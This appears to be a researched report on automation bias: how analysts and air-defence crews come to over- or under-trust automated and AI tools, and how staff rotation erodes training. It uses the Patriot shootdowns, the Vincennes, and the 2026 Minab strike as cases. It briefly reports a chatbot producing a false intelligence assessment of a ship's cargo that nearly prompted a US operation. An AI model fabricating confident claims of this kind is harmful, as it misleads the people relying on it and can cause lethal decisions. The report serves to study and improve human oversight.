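# Training Analysts to Question AI Outputs When Staff Rotate

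## Over-trust in AI tools and the problem of staff turnover

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability warrants, even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers have studied it in aviation, medicine and the armed forces. It is now relevant to a growing number of intelligence analysts, weapons crews and other staff who act on the output of AI tools. Organisations try to limit it by teaching staff how their tools fail. Where staff change posts every year or two, this training has to be repeated for each new arrival. Staff also get little practice in catching errors when a tool seldom makes them.

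Intelligence analysts try to find out what is happening in the world so that someone can decide what to do. *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, says that satellites, drones, intercepted signals and open sources now supply so much material that getting through it would take millions of analysts. Software therefore goes through the material first, and the analyst works from what it picks out. Airline pilots and air defence crews work in much the same way. This is called supervisory control, where the machine runs the task and a person monitors it and steps in when needed.

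### Errors of commission and omission

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes two kinds of error that automation bias tends to produce. People make errors of commission when they act on a wrong output, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the system raised no alert.

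A recent error of commission nearly led to a clash between the United States and China. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that an intelligence report placing components of a nuclear weapons programme aboard a Chinese ship in the Middle East circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the summary in Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026), a special operations analyst used a chatbot to assess intelligence from the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials discovered the mistake.

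CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and nobody has said publicly which chatbot was involved or how the error was discovered. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the case a textbook example of automation bias. That is probably right, though it is unclear from the published accounts what checks the analyst made or skipped.

Kahn and colleagues illustrate an error of omission with the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep hands on the wheel. Autopilot failed to pick out a trailer ahead, and the driver did not step in.

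### Why more suspicion is not the aim

Distrusting a correct system is also an error, and it can kill as many people. In 1988 the crew of the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with nearly 300 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues recount that the ship's Aegis air defence system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one.

Specialists call over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse", terms from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Causes of disuse include overestimating one's own ability and remembering the machine's past mistakes, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). *Trusting the Tool* (2026) names false alarms as a frequent cause.

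The goal is therefore calibrated reliance, which means following a system where it tends to be right and checking or overruling it where it tends to be wrong. Under the definition in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a person must be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and must then act on the difference. Someone can do the first but not the second, for instance by noticing a doubtful output and sending it up the chain anyway because the deadline is near.

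One established measure of automation bias, which *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes, counts the cases in which a person first had the right answer and then gave it up for the system's wrong one. A trainer who measured success by this count alone would reward trainees who ignored the tool altogether. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test has to score both catching the AI's errors and leaving its correct output alone.

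### How the tools fail

To judge how much to rely on a tool, analysts need to know its failure modes, the specific ways it repeatedly goes wrong. Five failure modes matter most for this kind of work.

Brittleness is a sharp loss of accuracy in situations unlike those a system was built or trained for. In the 2016 crash, Autopilot could not distinguish the white trailer from the bright sky behind it. Brittleness is hard to foresee because the difficulty of a task for a person is a poor guide to its difficulty for a machine. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the performance of leading AI systems as "jagged". In February 2026 those systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science, yet they struggled to count objects in an image or reason about physical space, which are both routine tasks for anyone who reads satellite pictures.

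Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can fabricate fluent statements that no evidence supports. The report on the Chinese ship shows how far a false output can spread, although it is unclear whether the chatbot invented the cargo or misread a real entry. A language model advises on every subject in the same voice, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out, so its wording gives little warning of a false output to a user who cannot check the subject. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have never asked where their data came from. Schneider thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident while seeing less of the data's origin.

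Stale or wrong input data can mislead people even when the software works as designed. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice on parts of the aircraft led to inconsistent speed readings. The autopilot shut off, and the crew's responses stalled the aircraft, which fell into the Atlantic. Outdated data give no warning as abrupt as an autopilot shutting off. Such data in the Maven Smart System, the US military's software for combining intelligence data and planning strikes, probably led to the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

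An adversary can also manipulate an AI system's inputs. After the United States struck Iran in early 2026, fake videos of attacks on the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln spread online, according to GovCon Wire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts*. US Central Command had to state that no missile had hit the ship. A tool summarising online posts at the time could have reported a burning carrier and listed many apparent sources, which would have reassured an analyst who only counted them.

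Finally, a tool's behaviour can change after an update. Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX to help keep the aircraft stable, and did not explain the change well to pilots. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilots had not responded to the software's unintended activation as Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment. Retraining an AI model creates the same difficulty for its users, because a list of known errors compiled before the retraining may no longer be accurate.

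### Why an accuracy figure does not tell an analyst when to check

Suppose a tool compares new and old satellite images of 1,000 sites, 20 of which have changed. It catches 90% of the changes and wrongly flags 5% of the unchanged sites.

| | Changed | Unchanged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flags are right, or about 27%. Yet the tool gave the correct answer for 949 of the 1,000 sites, and its vendor could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy. (A tool that never flagged anything would score 98%.)

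An analyst who takes "95% accurate" to mean that a flag is 95% likely to be right will pass on 49 false reports, which are errors of commission. An analyst who looks only at flagged sites will miss two real changes, which are errors of omission. An analyst who stops opening flags because nearly three in four are false will miss the 18 real changes among them. The sensible course is to check every flag before reporting it, which means looking at 67 sites instead of 1,000, with a real change at about one in four. The 933 unflagged sites include only two real changes, so it makes sense to sample them occasionally at most.

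That advice depends on how common changes are, which cannot be learned from the tool's specifications. If 200 of the 1,000 sites had changed, the same tool would produce 180 true flags and 40 false ones, so 82% of its flags would be correct. Its overall accuracy would be 94%, almost the same as before.

The average also doesn't show where the errors fall. In the example with 20 changes, 100 of the sites might lie under snow. If snow causes 40 of the 49 false flags, and two of the 18 true flags are at snowy sites, then only 2 of the 42 flags under snow are right (about 5%), compared with 16 of 25 (64%) elsewhere. The tool's overall figures are unchanged. An analyst has to know about the snow, not just the accuracy figure, to treat the two groups of flags differently.

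### Causes at three levels

Lack of such knowledge is one of several causes of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues sort the causes into three levels: the user, the technical design and the organisation.

At the user level, over-trust depends on experience with the technology and confidence in oneself and in the system. Kahn and colleagues cite research linking a little familiarity with the technology to overconfidence. Senior people can over-trust a system too. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, admitted that while testing Autopilot he drove past exits while immersed in emails and calls. As a remedy, Kahn and colleagues propose a qualification standard that would require people to show they understand a system before they use it.

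Design covers the interface and the feedback it gives. Airbus builds in limits that the pilot cannot exceed, while Boeing lets the pilot override the automation. Kahn and colleagues judge that either approach can work, but both companies have had problems. Boeing departed from its usual practice without telling crews clearly. On Air France Flight 447, an Airbus, the cockpit produced so many warnings at once that the pilots could hardly recognise a stall.

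A common design proposal is to have AI tools explain their outputs, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people accept the AI's recommendations more often, whether they were right or wrong. The human-AI teams did no better than when people saw only the answer and a confidence score. *Trusting the Tool* cites other work in which explanations did reduce over-reliance when checking the output was easy compared with doing the task alone. Explanations are therefore more likely to help an analyst who can open the original image in seconds than one who would have to translate forty intercepted calls.

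Organisations shape how much their staff rely on automated systems through training, procedures, incentives and unwritten norms. Kahn and colleagues trace the Patriot missile system's shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 partly to the way the US Army trained its crews. Their civilian example is the UK Post Office, which used a faulty non-AI accounting system. The Post Office wrongfully prosecuted 736 people who ran local branches, because it seemed easier to believe that hundreds of them were stealing than that the software had a fault.

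CNN's sources warned that pressure for speed could lead analysts to accept AI conclusions without enough checking. In *Judgment Under tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that digital platforms that reward speed gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain, and that the damage rarely shows up as immediate error. The experimental evidence is less clear, as some studies reviewed in *Stuck on Suggestions* found more reliance on automation under time pressure and others found less.

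The three-level account is based on a handful of accidents, so it cannot show how much each level contributes. It does show that a training course directly affects only the user, while the organisation decides whether anyone repeats the course.

### Rotation and quiet periods

Rotation, the planned movement of staff to new posts after a fixed period called a tour, regularly removes user-level knowledge from a unit. Each newcomer needs time to learn to judge the tool's outputs well, and this time to proficiency uses up part of a tour that may last only a year or two. Newcomers also bring habits from other tools. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who first used a more capable automated system carried their trust over to other systems that might be less capable. Analysts who move between units could easily do the same, because parts of the US government use different AI tools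 under different orders and safety standards, according to US officials who spoke to CNN and were cited in The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. When the only person who knows about a tool's weakness leaves, the unit loses that knowledge unless it has become institutional knowledge, which is what an organisation still knows how to do after the people who learned it have left.

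Analysts cannot learn from mistakes on the job during quiet periods. Someone who sees no errors for months has no reason to adjust their trust, and their checking skills fade if they go unused (skill decay). Intelligence analysts also often never find out whether they were right. Dstl distinguishes puzzles, which have checkable answers, from mysteries, which do not, such as a country's foreign policy in ten years' time. Months without known errors may mean that the tool was right or that nobody noticed its mistakes. Trainers can supply the missing errors through case-based training, which uses worked accounts of particular successes and failures, or through planted test items, which are known artificial targets or errors that supervisors insert into routine work to train and measure the person checking.

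## Patriot and Aegis: how the Army and the Navy trained crews to trust or doubt a machine

The US Army's Patriot air defence system has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks and classifies an object in the sky but launches a missile only if a person authorises it. In automatic mode, it launches unless a person stops it. The crew can abort a missile in flight in either mode. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

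Much of the public record on how the Army had trained those units comes from one person, John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He studied the shootdowns at the request of the general in charge of Army air defence. The full reports of the Army's boards of inquiry are classified, so outsiders know their findings on training mainly from the phrases Hawley quotes. He is well informed but not neutral, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992.

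### A mode borrowed from another system

Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that one of the contractor's engineers told him the logic of automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down ballistic missiles. Safeguard was designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where hesitating was far more dangerous than firing at the wrong target. Patriot works lower down, in airspace it shares with friendly jets, and has many more chances to misidentify a target. Automatic mode also gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement once it had begun.

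Hawley worked on early studies suggesting that this logic was too brittle to use against aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode.

The 1991 Gulf War changed that. Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, which left crews too little time to work through every step of an engagement, so they switched to automatic. Analysts still dispute how many Scuds they hit, but the Army was delighted with Patriot after the war. It did not act on anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

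### The Tornado and the F-18

On 23 March 2003 a British Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The crew believed it was heading straight for them. According to Britain's Ministry of Defence, the battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and the Tornado did not respond. The battery was also operating alone, without the links that would have shown its crew the wider air traffic. The crew had under ten seconds to decide. They fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed, and killed both airmen, an error of commission.

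Commanders then wanted a second check before any launch. Units put their launchers on standby, so Patriot could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, electromagnetic interference gave the radar a false track, which the computer classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who oversaw several batteries from battalion level, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so readying a launcher removed the only thing preventing a shot, and the first available launcher fired. Patriot's newest interceptor, the PAC-3, turns on its own seeker as it nears its target. With no ballistic missile there, the seeker found a US Navy F-18, and the pilot died. Hawley has never believed that the crew knew for certain what they had engaged.

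The Tornado and F-18 losses involved different mistakes. Patriot misclassified the Tornado, and the Patriot crew had no habit of doubting its classifications. In the F-18's case, the tactical director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. A lesson on how Patriot misclassifies aircraft might have helped with the Tornado, but it would have done little for the tactical director, who needed to understand how automatic mode interacted with a workaround. Because the workaround was only days old, no course given before the war could have covered that interaction.

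An Army board recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war. Nine destroyed ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were mistakes. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down one aircraft for roughly every 20,000 flights. Both figures are correct because friendly aircraft far outnumbered Iraqi missiles, so even a very rare misclassification could account for a large share of the launches, much as false flags outnumbered true ones in the satellite example.

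Some accounts count three friendly-fire incidents. In the third, an American F-16 pilot, warned that a radar had locked onto the plane, fired a missile at what turned out to be a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt. The incident is not among the 11 engagements because the battery did not fire.

### What the Army had taught its crews

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, describes an organisation that taught trust directly, with a culture that emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." The boards of inquiry criticised Patriot's training for stressing "rote drills" over "the exercise of high-level judgment".

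Rote drills suit some of a Patriot crew's work, such as setting up the equipment, which takes the same steps in the same order every time. Practising those steps makes a crew quick and safe. The Army taught the air battle in much the same way, although the right response to an ambiguous track depends on what else is happening. Its evaluations tested the same drills, so crews that performed them well and their commanders had reason to think the crews were ready for combat.

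The certification system added to this. Patriot crews progress through a series of numbered "gunnery tables", and Table VIII was the entry-level standard for a crew. Specialists interviewed for Hawley and Mares's *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (2007) often called it a "learners permit". A crew at that level can cope when things are as they appear. Units needed certified crews to fill the duty roster, so training focused on certification. The Army's board was referring to Table VIII when it judged Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

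The Army also failed to teach crews about a fault it had found in Patriot. Operational tests before the war had shown that the system sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Developers looked for technical remedies, but in the meantime the Army did not address the fault in training, tactics or procedures. Crews continued to believe that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. This is perhaps the most damaging of Hawley's findings, because a failure mode found in testing is exactly what a trainer needs.

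The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and recommended giving operators more control and training them on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, agreed but warned that if trainers simply add the two events of 2003 to their scenarios, crews learn to spot those events and treat them as faults that somebody has already dealt with, while the next surprise will be different. Trainees also start to recognise and game a scenario after it has been used about three times with the same group.

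Drawing on earlier research, Hawley and his co-authors wrote that operators of an imperfect system should learn how reliable it is likely to be, what mechanisms cause its errors, and which situations trigger them. This training for calibrated reliance depends on developers being "brutally honest" about where the system fails. Hawley and his co-authors doubted that even well-prepared operators could always tell in time which kind of situation they were in.

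### The warning of 1992 and the loss of experience

In 1992 Hawley was working on a command-and-control project at Fort Bliss in Texas, then the home of the Army's air defence school. From the research on automation and his own knowledge of Patriot, he concluded that the Army would run into trouble if it kept using automatic mode as it had in the Gulf War. He argued this to the people who developed the system and its training but did not persuade them. He then wrote up his argument as a working paper. The project ended, and he moved to other work.

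After the 2003 shootdowns, Hawley gave the old paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A technical specialist on the investigating team told him that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war. That judgment may owe something to hindsight, since a paper listing the general hazards of automation will fit many accidents. Hawley himself claims only that specialists in his field can foresee what kinds of error will happen, but not when or how often.

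Staff turnover does not explain why the warning failed, because the paper still existed in 2003 and its author still worked for the Army. A paper is institutional knowledge only if it changes what crews do, and no one in the Army had a duty to act on this one.

Turnover did weaken the crews themselves. After 1991 the Army staffed its operating crews with less experienced people and cut their training. It tended to assign inexperienced people to key positions, and it moved them on before they became proficient. Hawley and his co-authors compared the time needed to qualify as a Patriot operator with the time for similar jobs elsewhere.

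| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Army Patriot control officer | about 8 months |
| US Army Patriot control assistant (enlisted) | about 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot control officer | at least 31 months |
| US en route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months |

The American Patriot figures are estimates from conversations with specialists, and each includes as little as four months of on-the-job training. For comparison, the paper cites a rule of thumb that reaching the lowest level of expertise in a complex skill takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work. The Israeli figure includes time served in junior roles and officer training, so the gap in Patriot instruction is smaller than it appears in the table. The comparison does not measure how many mistakes each group makes, and the paper does not present either the Israeli or the air traffic model as the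 right answer.

Air traffic controllers who move to another centre start on-the-job training again, although experienced ones may finish it faster. The Federal Aviation Administration thus assumes that newcomers lack local knowledge, whatever their general skill. Israeli operators take periodic hands-on exams after qualifying, and anyone who fails comes off alert duty automatically.

Hawley and his co-authors also pointed to a solution the Army already uses in its aviation branch, where warrant officers fly throughout their careers while commissioned officers move on to staff and command posts. A similar track for Patriot operators would deal with the cause of the problem, which faster training cannot do.

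### What changed after 2003, and what did not

After the F-18's loss, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, first responded by withdrawing their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Getting permission for each shot often takes too long to stop a ballistic missile, so this effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles. If it had, people could have died because the remedy for over-reliance on Patriot had left the system unused.

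The Army then made more considered changes, accepting that the system was not always right and adding oversight to the decision to fire. Instructors brought incidents like those of 2003 into training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Engineers added a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley explained in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). With Weapon Safe on, operators must explicitly approve each engagement, so units no longer need to put launchers on standby to prevent an automatic shot.

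The length of training barely changed, and the Army still moved people out of hands-on roles too soon. Hawley's team saw the consequences in 2005 and 2006, when a unit prepared to test new Patriot software designed to fix many of the problems of 2003. The unit completed its training events without reaching the performance goals. During the test, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were "all-too-frequent". Testers often rewrote events to make up for what the crews could not do, which made the results less informative. The Army's evaluators concluded that the new software required more of its operators than the Army's training standard provided, and the Pentagon's director of testing said the same of a later Patriot test.

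Hawley found a bureaucratic reason why these faults persisted. When a test exposes a fault in equipment, the programme manager has to produce a plan for correcting it before the equipment's release, and an independent evaluator tracks the plan's progress. If the fault is in training, the evaluator can only inform the commands responsible, which do not have to reply.

By 2017 Hawley thought the problems had been only partly corrected. Crews in tests still made errors like those of 2003, especially when something unexpected happened. He had come to question what "adequately trained" could mean for people who supervise a nearly autonomous weapon. The general who commissioned his study had described the difficulty as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect crews to stay vigilant under those conditions.

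### Two attempts to train judgement

After its first assessment, the Laboratory worked for five years with the air defence community on remedies. Hawley's team and the Army's air defence school set up a training demonstration with soldiers from an operational unit, described in the Laboratory report *Reconfigurable tactical operations simulator (RTOS) operational demonstration in 5-52 Air Defense Artillery* (Hawley, 2007). The team supplied stand-alone simulators, prototype lessons and experienced soldiers as instructors. The teaching method was deliberate practice, in which trainees repeat specific skills while an expert watches and corrects them.

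The demonstration was meant to show what such training would look like, how well it would work and how soldiers would receive it. In Armed Forces Journal, Hawley called the results positive on every count but gave no figures. Units could later acquire the simulators, but the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part, got little follow-up. Simulators remain when their users leave, whereas deliberate practice needs expert instructors, and the Army's personnel system kept moving them.

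The Army Research Institute, a separate body, later tried a cheaper approach that needs no instructor. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes a computer course of five modules, built around an imaginary air defence mission in the southeastern United States. At each decision point, the trainee chooses or ranks possible actions and marks which facts mattered. The program compares the answers with those of senior Patriot specialists and explains the specialists' reasoning. In the later modules, feedback comes less often and poor decisions make later situations worse, so trainees must work out for themselves where they went wrong.

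Twenty soldiers at Fort Bragg in North Carolina tried the course, which took a little over two hours on average. Their mean scores fell from 76% on the first module to 64% on the second and to between 42% and 53% on the last three, which were deliberately harder. The soldiers rated their own skills in 11 areas before and after training, and their ratings improved by a statistically significant amount in six. The study shows that soldiers found the course useful, but it had no untrained comparison group or later test, so it cannot show that they would question a false track six months later.

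The 20 soldiers were a small sample from one brigade, and 11 of them had been in their posts for six months or less. When asked about their earlier training, 15 said that their unit's engagement training often or always focused on remembering and understanding procedures. Six said they had never, or only occasionally, had training that required them to counter a wrong classification, although such an error had killed the Tornado's crew more than a decade earlier.

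Graves and colleagues also found that Patriot batteries had no official trainer post, so someone took on the training as an extra duty, often with little or no preparation. One battery had appointed a junior soldier because of staff turnover and the soldier's "knack for teaching".

Certification before an overseas mission worked differently. An outside team ran several simulated air battles a day, each followed by a review, and adapted later battles to the weaknesses it had seen. The contractors who operated the simulators were retired Patriot warrant officers and sergeants, skilled at introducing new situations on the spot, and they did not rotate with the units. For an organisation with short tours, this arrangement looks more promising than either experiment because the experts stay in place and each new crew trains with them. Graves and colleagues did not measure its effect on later performance.

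### Aegis and the opposite error

The Navy's Aegis system links a warship's radar, computers and missiles, and like Patriot, it can fire automatically. Kahn and colleagues describe the Army's use of Patriot as biased towards the system and the Navy's use of Aegis as biased towards the human. The captain and senior watch officers decide beforehand which threats, if any, Aegis may engage by itself, and the crew normally decides whether to fire.

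The Army and Navy crews differed in size as well as culture. In a warship's combat information centre, a team works under the captain, whereas two people in a van made the firing decision in a Patriot battery. After 2003 the Army tested a larger coordination centre for Patriot battalions, which Hawley compares to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser. A larger team can check more information, but this helps only if its members speak up.

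The cruiser USS Vincennes had such a team when it shot down the Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airport that the Iranian military also used. Somebody identified the aircraft as an F-14 fighter, and crew members reported that it was descending although Aegis showed it climbing. About seven minutes after take-off, the Vincennes fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation concluded that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data had probably played a major part. The crew expected an attack and interpreted what they saw to fit that expectation.

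The Patriot crew trusted incorrect output from their system, while the crew of the Vincennes overrode correct output from Aegis. Both crews had very little time and thought they were under attack. The Vincennes crew needed the habit of rechecking the altitude reading against what they were telling the captain.

### What the Navy learned about teams

The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). According to Hawley and Mares, the Navy concluded after more than ten years of research that the quality of a decision depended mainly on how well the crew understood the situation, which required deep technical and tactical expertise. It also concluded that training had to develop the ability to adapt when a situation did not fit the drill, and that ships had to train whole teams because individual competence did not guarantee a competent crew.

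The Army's boards reached nearly the same conclusions about Patriot 15 years after the Vincennes incident. Specialists had discussed the incident widely, but Hawley found no mention of it in the Army's human-factors assessments of Patriot. Lessons can be lost between services as well as between successive crews.

Hawley's reports repeat the Navy's conclusions without giving any measured effects. Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty tested team training directly in a TADMUS experiment. They taught teams to recognise rising stress and change how they coordinated, for instance by passing on information before being asked. The trained teams improved and did better than a control group in simulated missions. This is stronger evidence than either Patriot training study provides, because it compares trained teams with teams that did not have the training. But the simulations took place soon after the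 training, so the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts once team members start to leave. Rotation probably harms team skills more than individual ones, since a single departure changes the group and, as Hawley and colleagues note, a crew needs time working together to become effective.

On 22 December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F-18 from the aircraft carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, pointed to too little training between the cruiser and the rest of the carrier's group, and to a team on the cruiser that did not challenge the decision forcefully enough. These are failures of teamwork, which TADMUS had set out to train, and the Navy had studied the problem more closely than any other service. Still, one incident in a long and intense deployment does not prove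 that the fleet had forgotten TADMUS.

Some organisations seem to stay alert for long periods. Hawley's examples include nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks. These organisations study near misses for signs of deeper problems and let the people with the most expertise make urgent decisions, whatever their rank. Several had to build a separate subculture that often put them at odds with their parent organisation. Hawley judged that the Army's Patriot units were not in this group in 2003 and still were not in 2017.

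### Was the software the deeper cause?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the deeper cause of such accidents is often how armed forces acquire software. When developers settle the requirements at the start and hear little from operators until the system is almost finished, they build in hazards that crews later have to manage. On this view, a Patriot unit's training and culture matter less than decisions made years earlier, while the system was being developed.

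Much of Hawley's evidence supports Ding. He describes Pentagon acquisition as an "irreversible waterfall", in which most serious evaluation happens too late to change the design. Patriot's automatic mode came from a system with a different purpose, and its developers did not fix the classification errors that tests had revealed. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad, given the weapons Iraq was known to have. The display on the Vincennes showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so a stressed operator had to compare successive readings.

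The F-18 shootdown is the best case for Ding's argument. The software made readying a launcher equivalent to firing it, and units had kept launchers on standby because they had no better way to prevent an automatic shot. Weapon Safe later gave them one. If it had existed and been switched on that day, the tactical director's order would have readied the launchers without firing them. A control like that protects new crews as well as experienced ones.

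The Tornado shootdown fits less well. The Patriot crew decided to fire, so requiring human consent would have changed nothing unless the crew had also learned to doubt the classification. The software also can't explain why the Army kept automatic mode off in 1984 and relied on it after 1991. The mode had the same basic weakness throughout, but the Army's confidence in it changed. The 2006 test also counts against a purely technical account, since crews using software meant to correct the failures of 2003 still had friendly-fire incidents. Ding could fairly reply that the new software was more complex and made the crews' work more demanding.

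The two explanations are also hard to separate because acquisition officials helped decide which problems were treated as training problems. Hawley reviewed 20 years of assessments and found that evaluators commonly dismissed difficulties with human performance as isolated training issues that somebody could fix later, though for the most part nobody did. In their request for approval to release the software from the 2006 test, the Army's developers mostly ignored the training failures that the test had just exposed.

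## The Minab school strike of 2026: stale data and unused warnings

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military's target database still listed the building as part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. The Americans who prepared the opening strikes had years to question that classification, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had under ten seconds to question theirs.

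The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its findings. Satellite images show fairly precisely when the site changed. Anonymous officials are the main source on why nobody acted on the change, and they disagree about how much AI had to do with it.

### How a base became a school

In satellite images from 2013, the school building and the base share a compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which retells a CNN investigation. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the new entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and shows that an outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. The school also had its own website, and Reuters (2026) consulted archived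 copies of it.

On the morning of the strike, bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40. Staff at the school in Minab decided to send the children home and telephoned parents to come early, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. One father collected his 10-year-old son and drove to a supermarket. Ten minutes later he heard the explosions. Munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound. The Associated Press could not establish how many struck the school, though Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) puts the number at two Tomahawk cruise missiles.

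President Trump at first blamed Iran, which does not have Tomahawks. Within a week, the first two stages of the military's own damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible, Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to an early account that Human Rights Watch (2026) cites.

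Counts of the dead differ, partly because Iran kept most foreign journalists out and shut down the internet.

| Who counted | Dead | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | 168 children and 14 adults | Cohen |
| Iranian authorities, speaking to The New York Times | at least 175 | Human Rights Watch |
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva | 150 students | Reuters |
| The prosecutor in Minab | 156, including 120 pupils | Crust News |
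| Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts | 157 to 168, including at least 123 children | Associated Press |

Airwars has the best-supported count, having spent months matching names to open sources to identify 157 of the dead. The prosecutor's total is almost the same. The figure of 182, which adds state media's counts of 168 children and 14 adults, is probably too high. Associated Press gives 168 as state media's total for everyone killed, so somebody may have added the adults to a total that already included them. Airwars also identified 34 adults, more than twice the number in state media's version.

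### The note in a tool that planners did not use

One analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. That tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops its targets, so the note never reached the commanders. A US official similarly told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that word did not spread far enough among intelligence and military staff to reach the people who developed targets.

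The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency is years behind schedule in replacing it with an automated system called MARS. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. The US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020, and some target data used during the mid-2010s campaign in Syria were 10 or 20 years old, so the Minab record was not unusually neglected.

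The 2019 note is a clear example of knowledge that an organisation has but cannot use. Hawley's 1992 warning about Patriot stayed in a working paper that no one in the Army had a duty to act on. The Minab note was in an official system, and a colleague who looked there might have found it, but a planner who opened the target record would have seen no sign that the note existed. Over seven years, three people on two-year tours could have passed through the same desk. It is not publicly known whether the analyst had moved on by 2026. An analyst still working on the same part of Iran might have remembered the school when the strike list was drawn up, but a unit with regular rotation cannot count on that.

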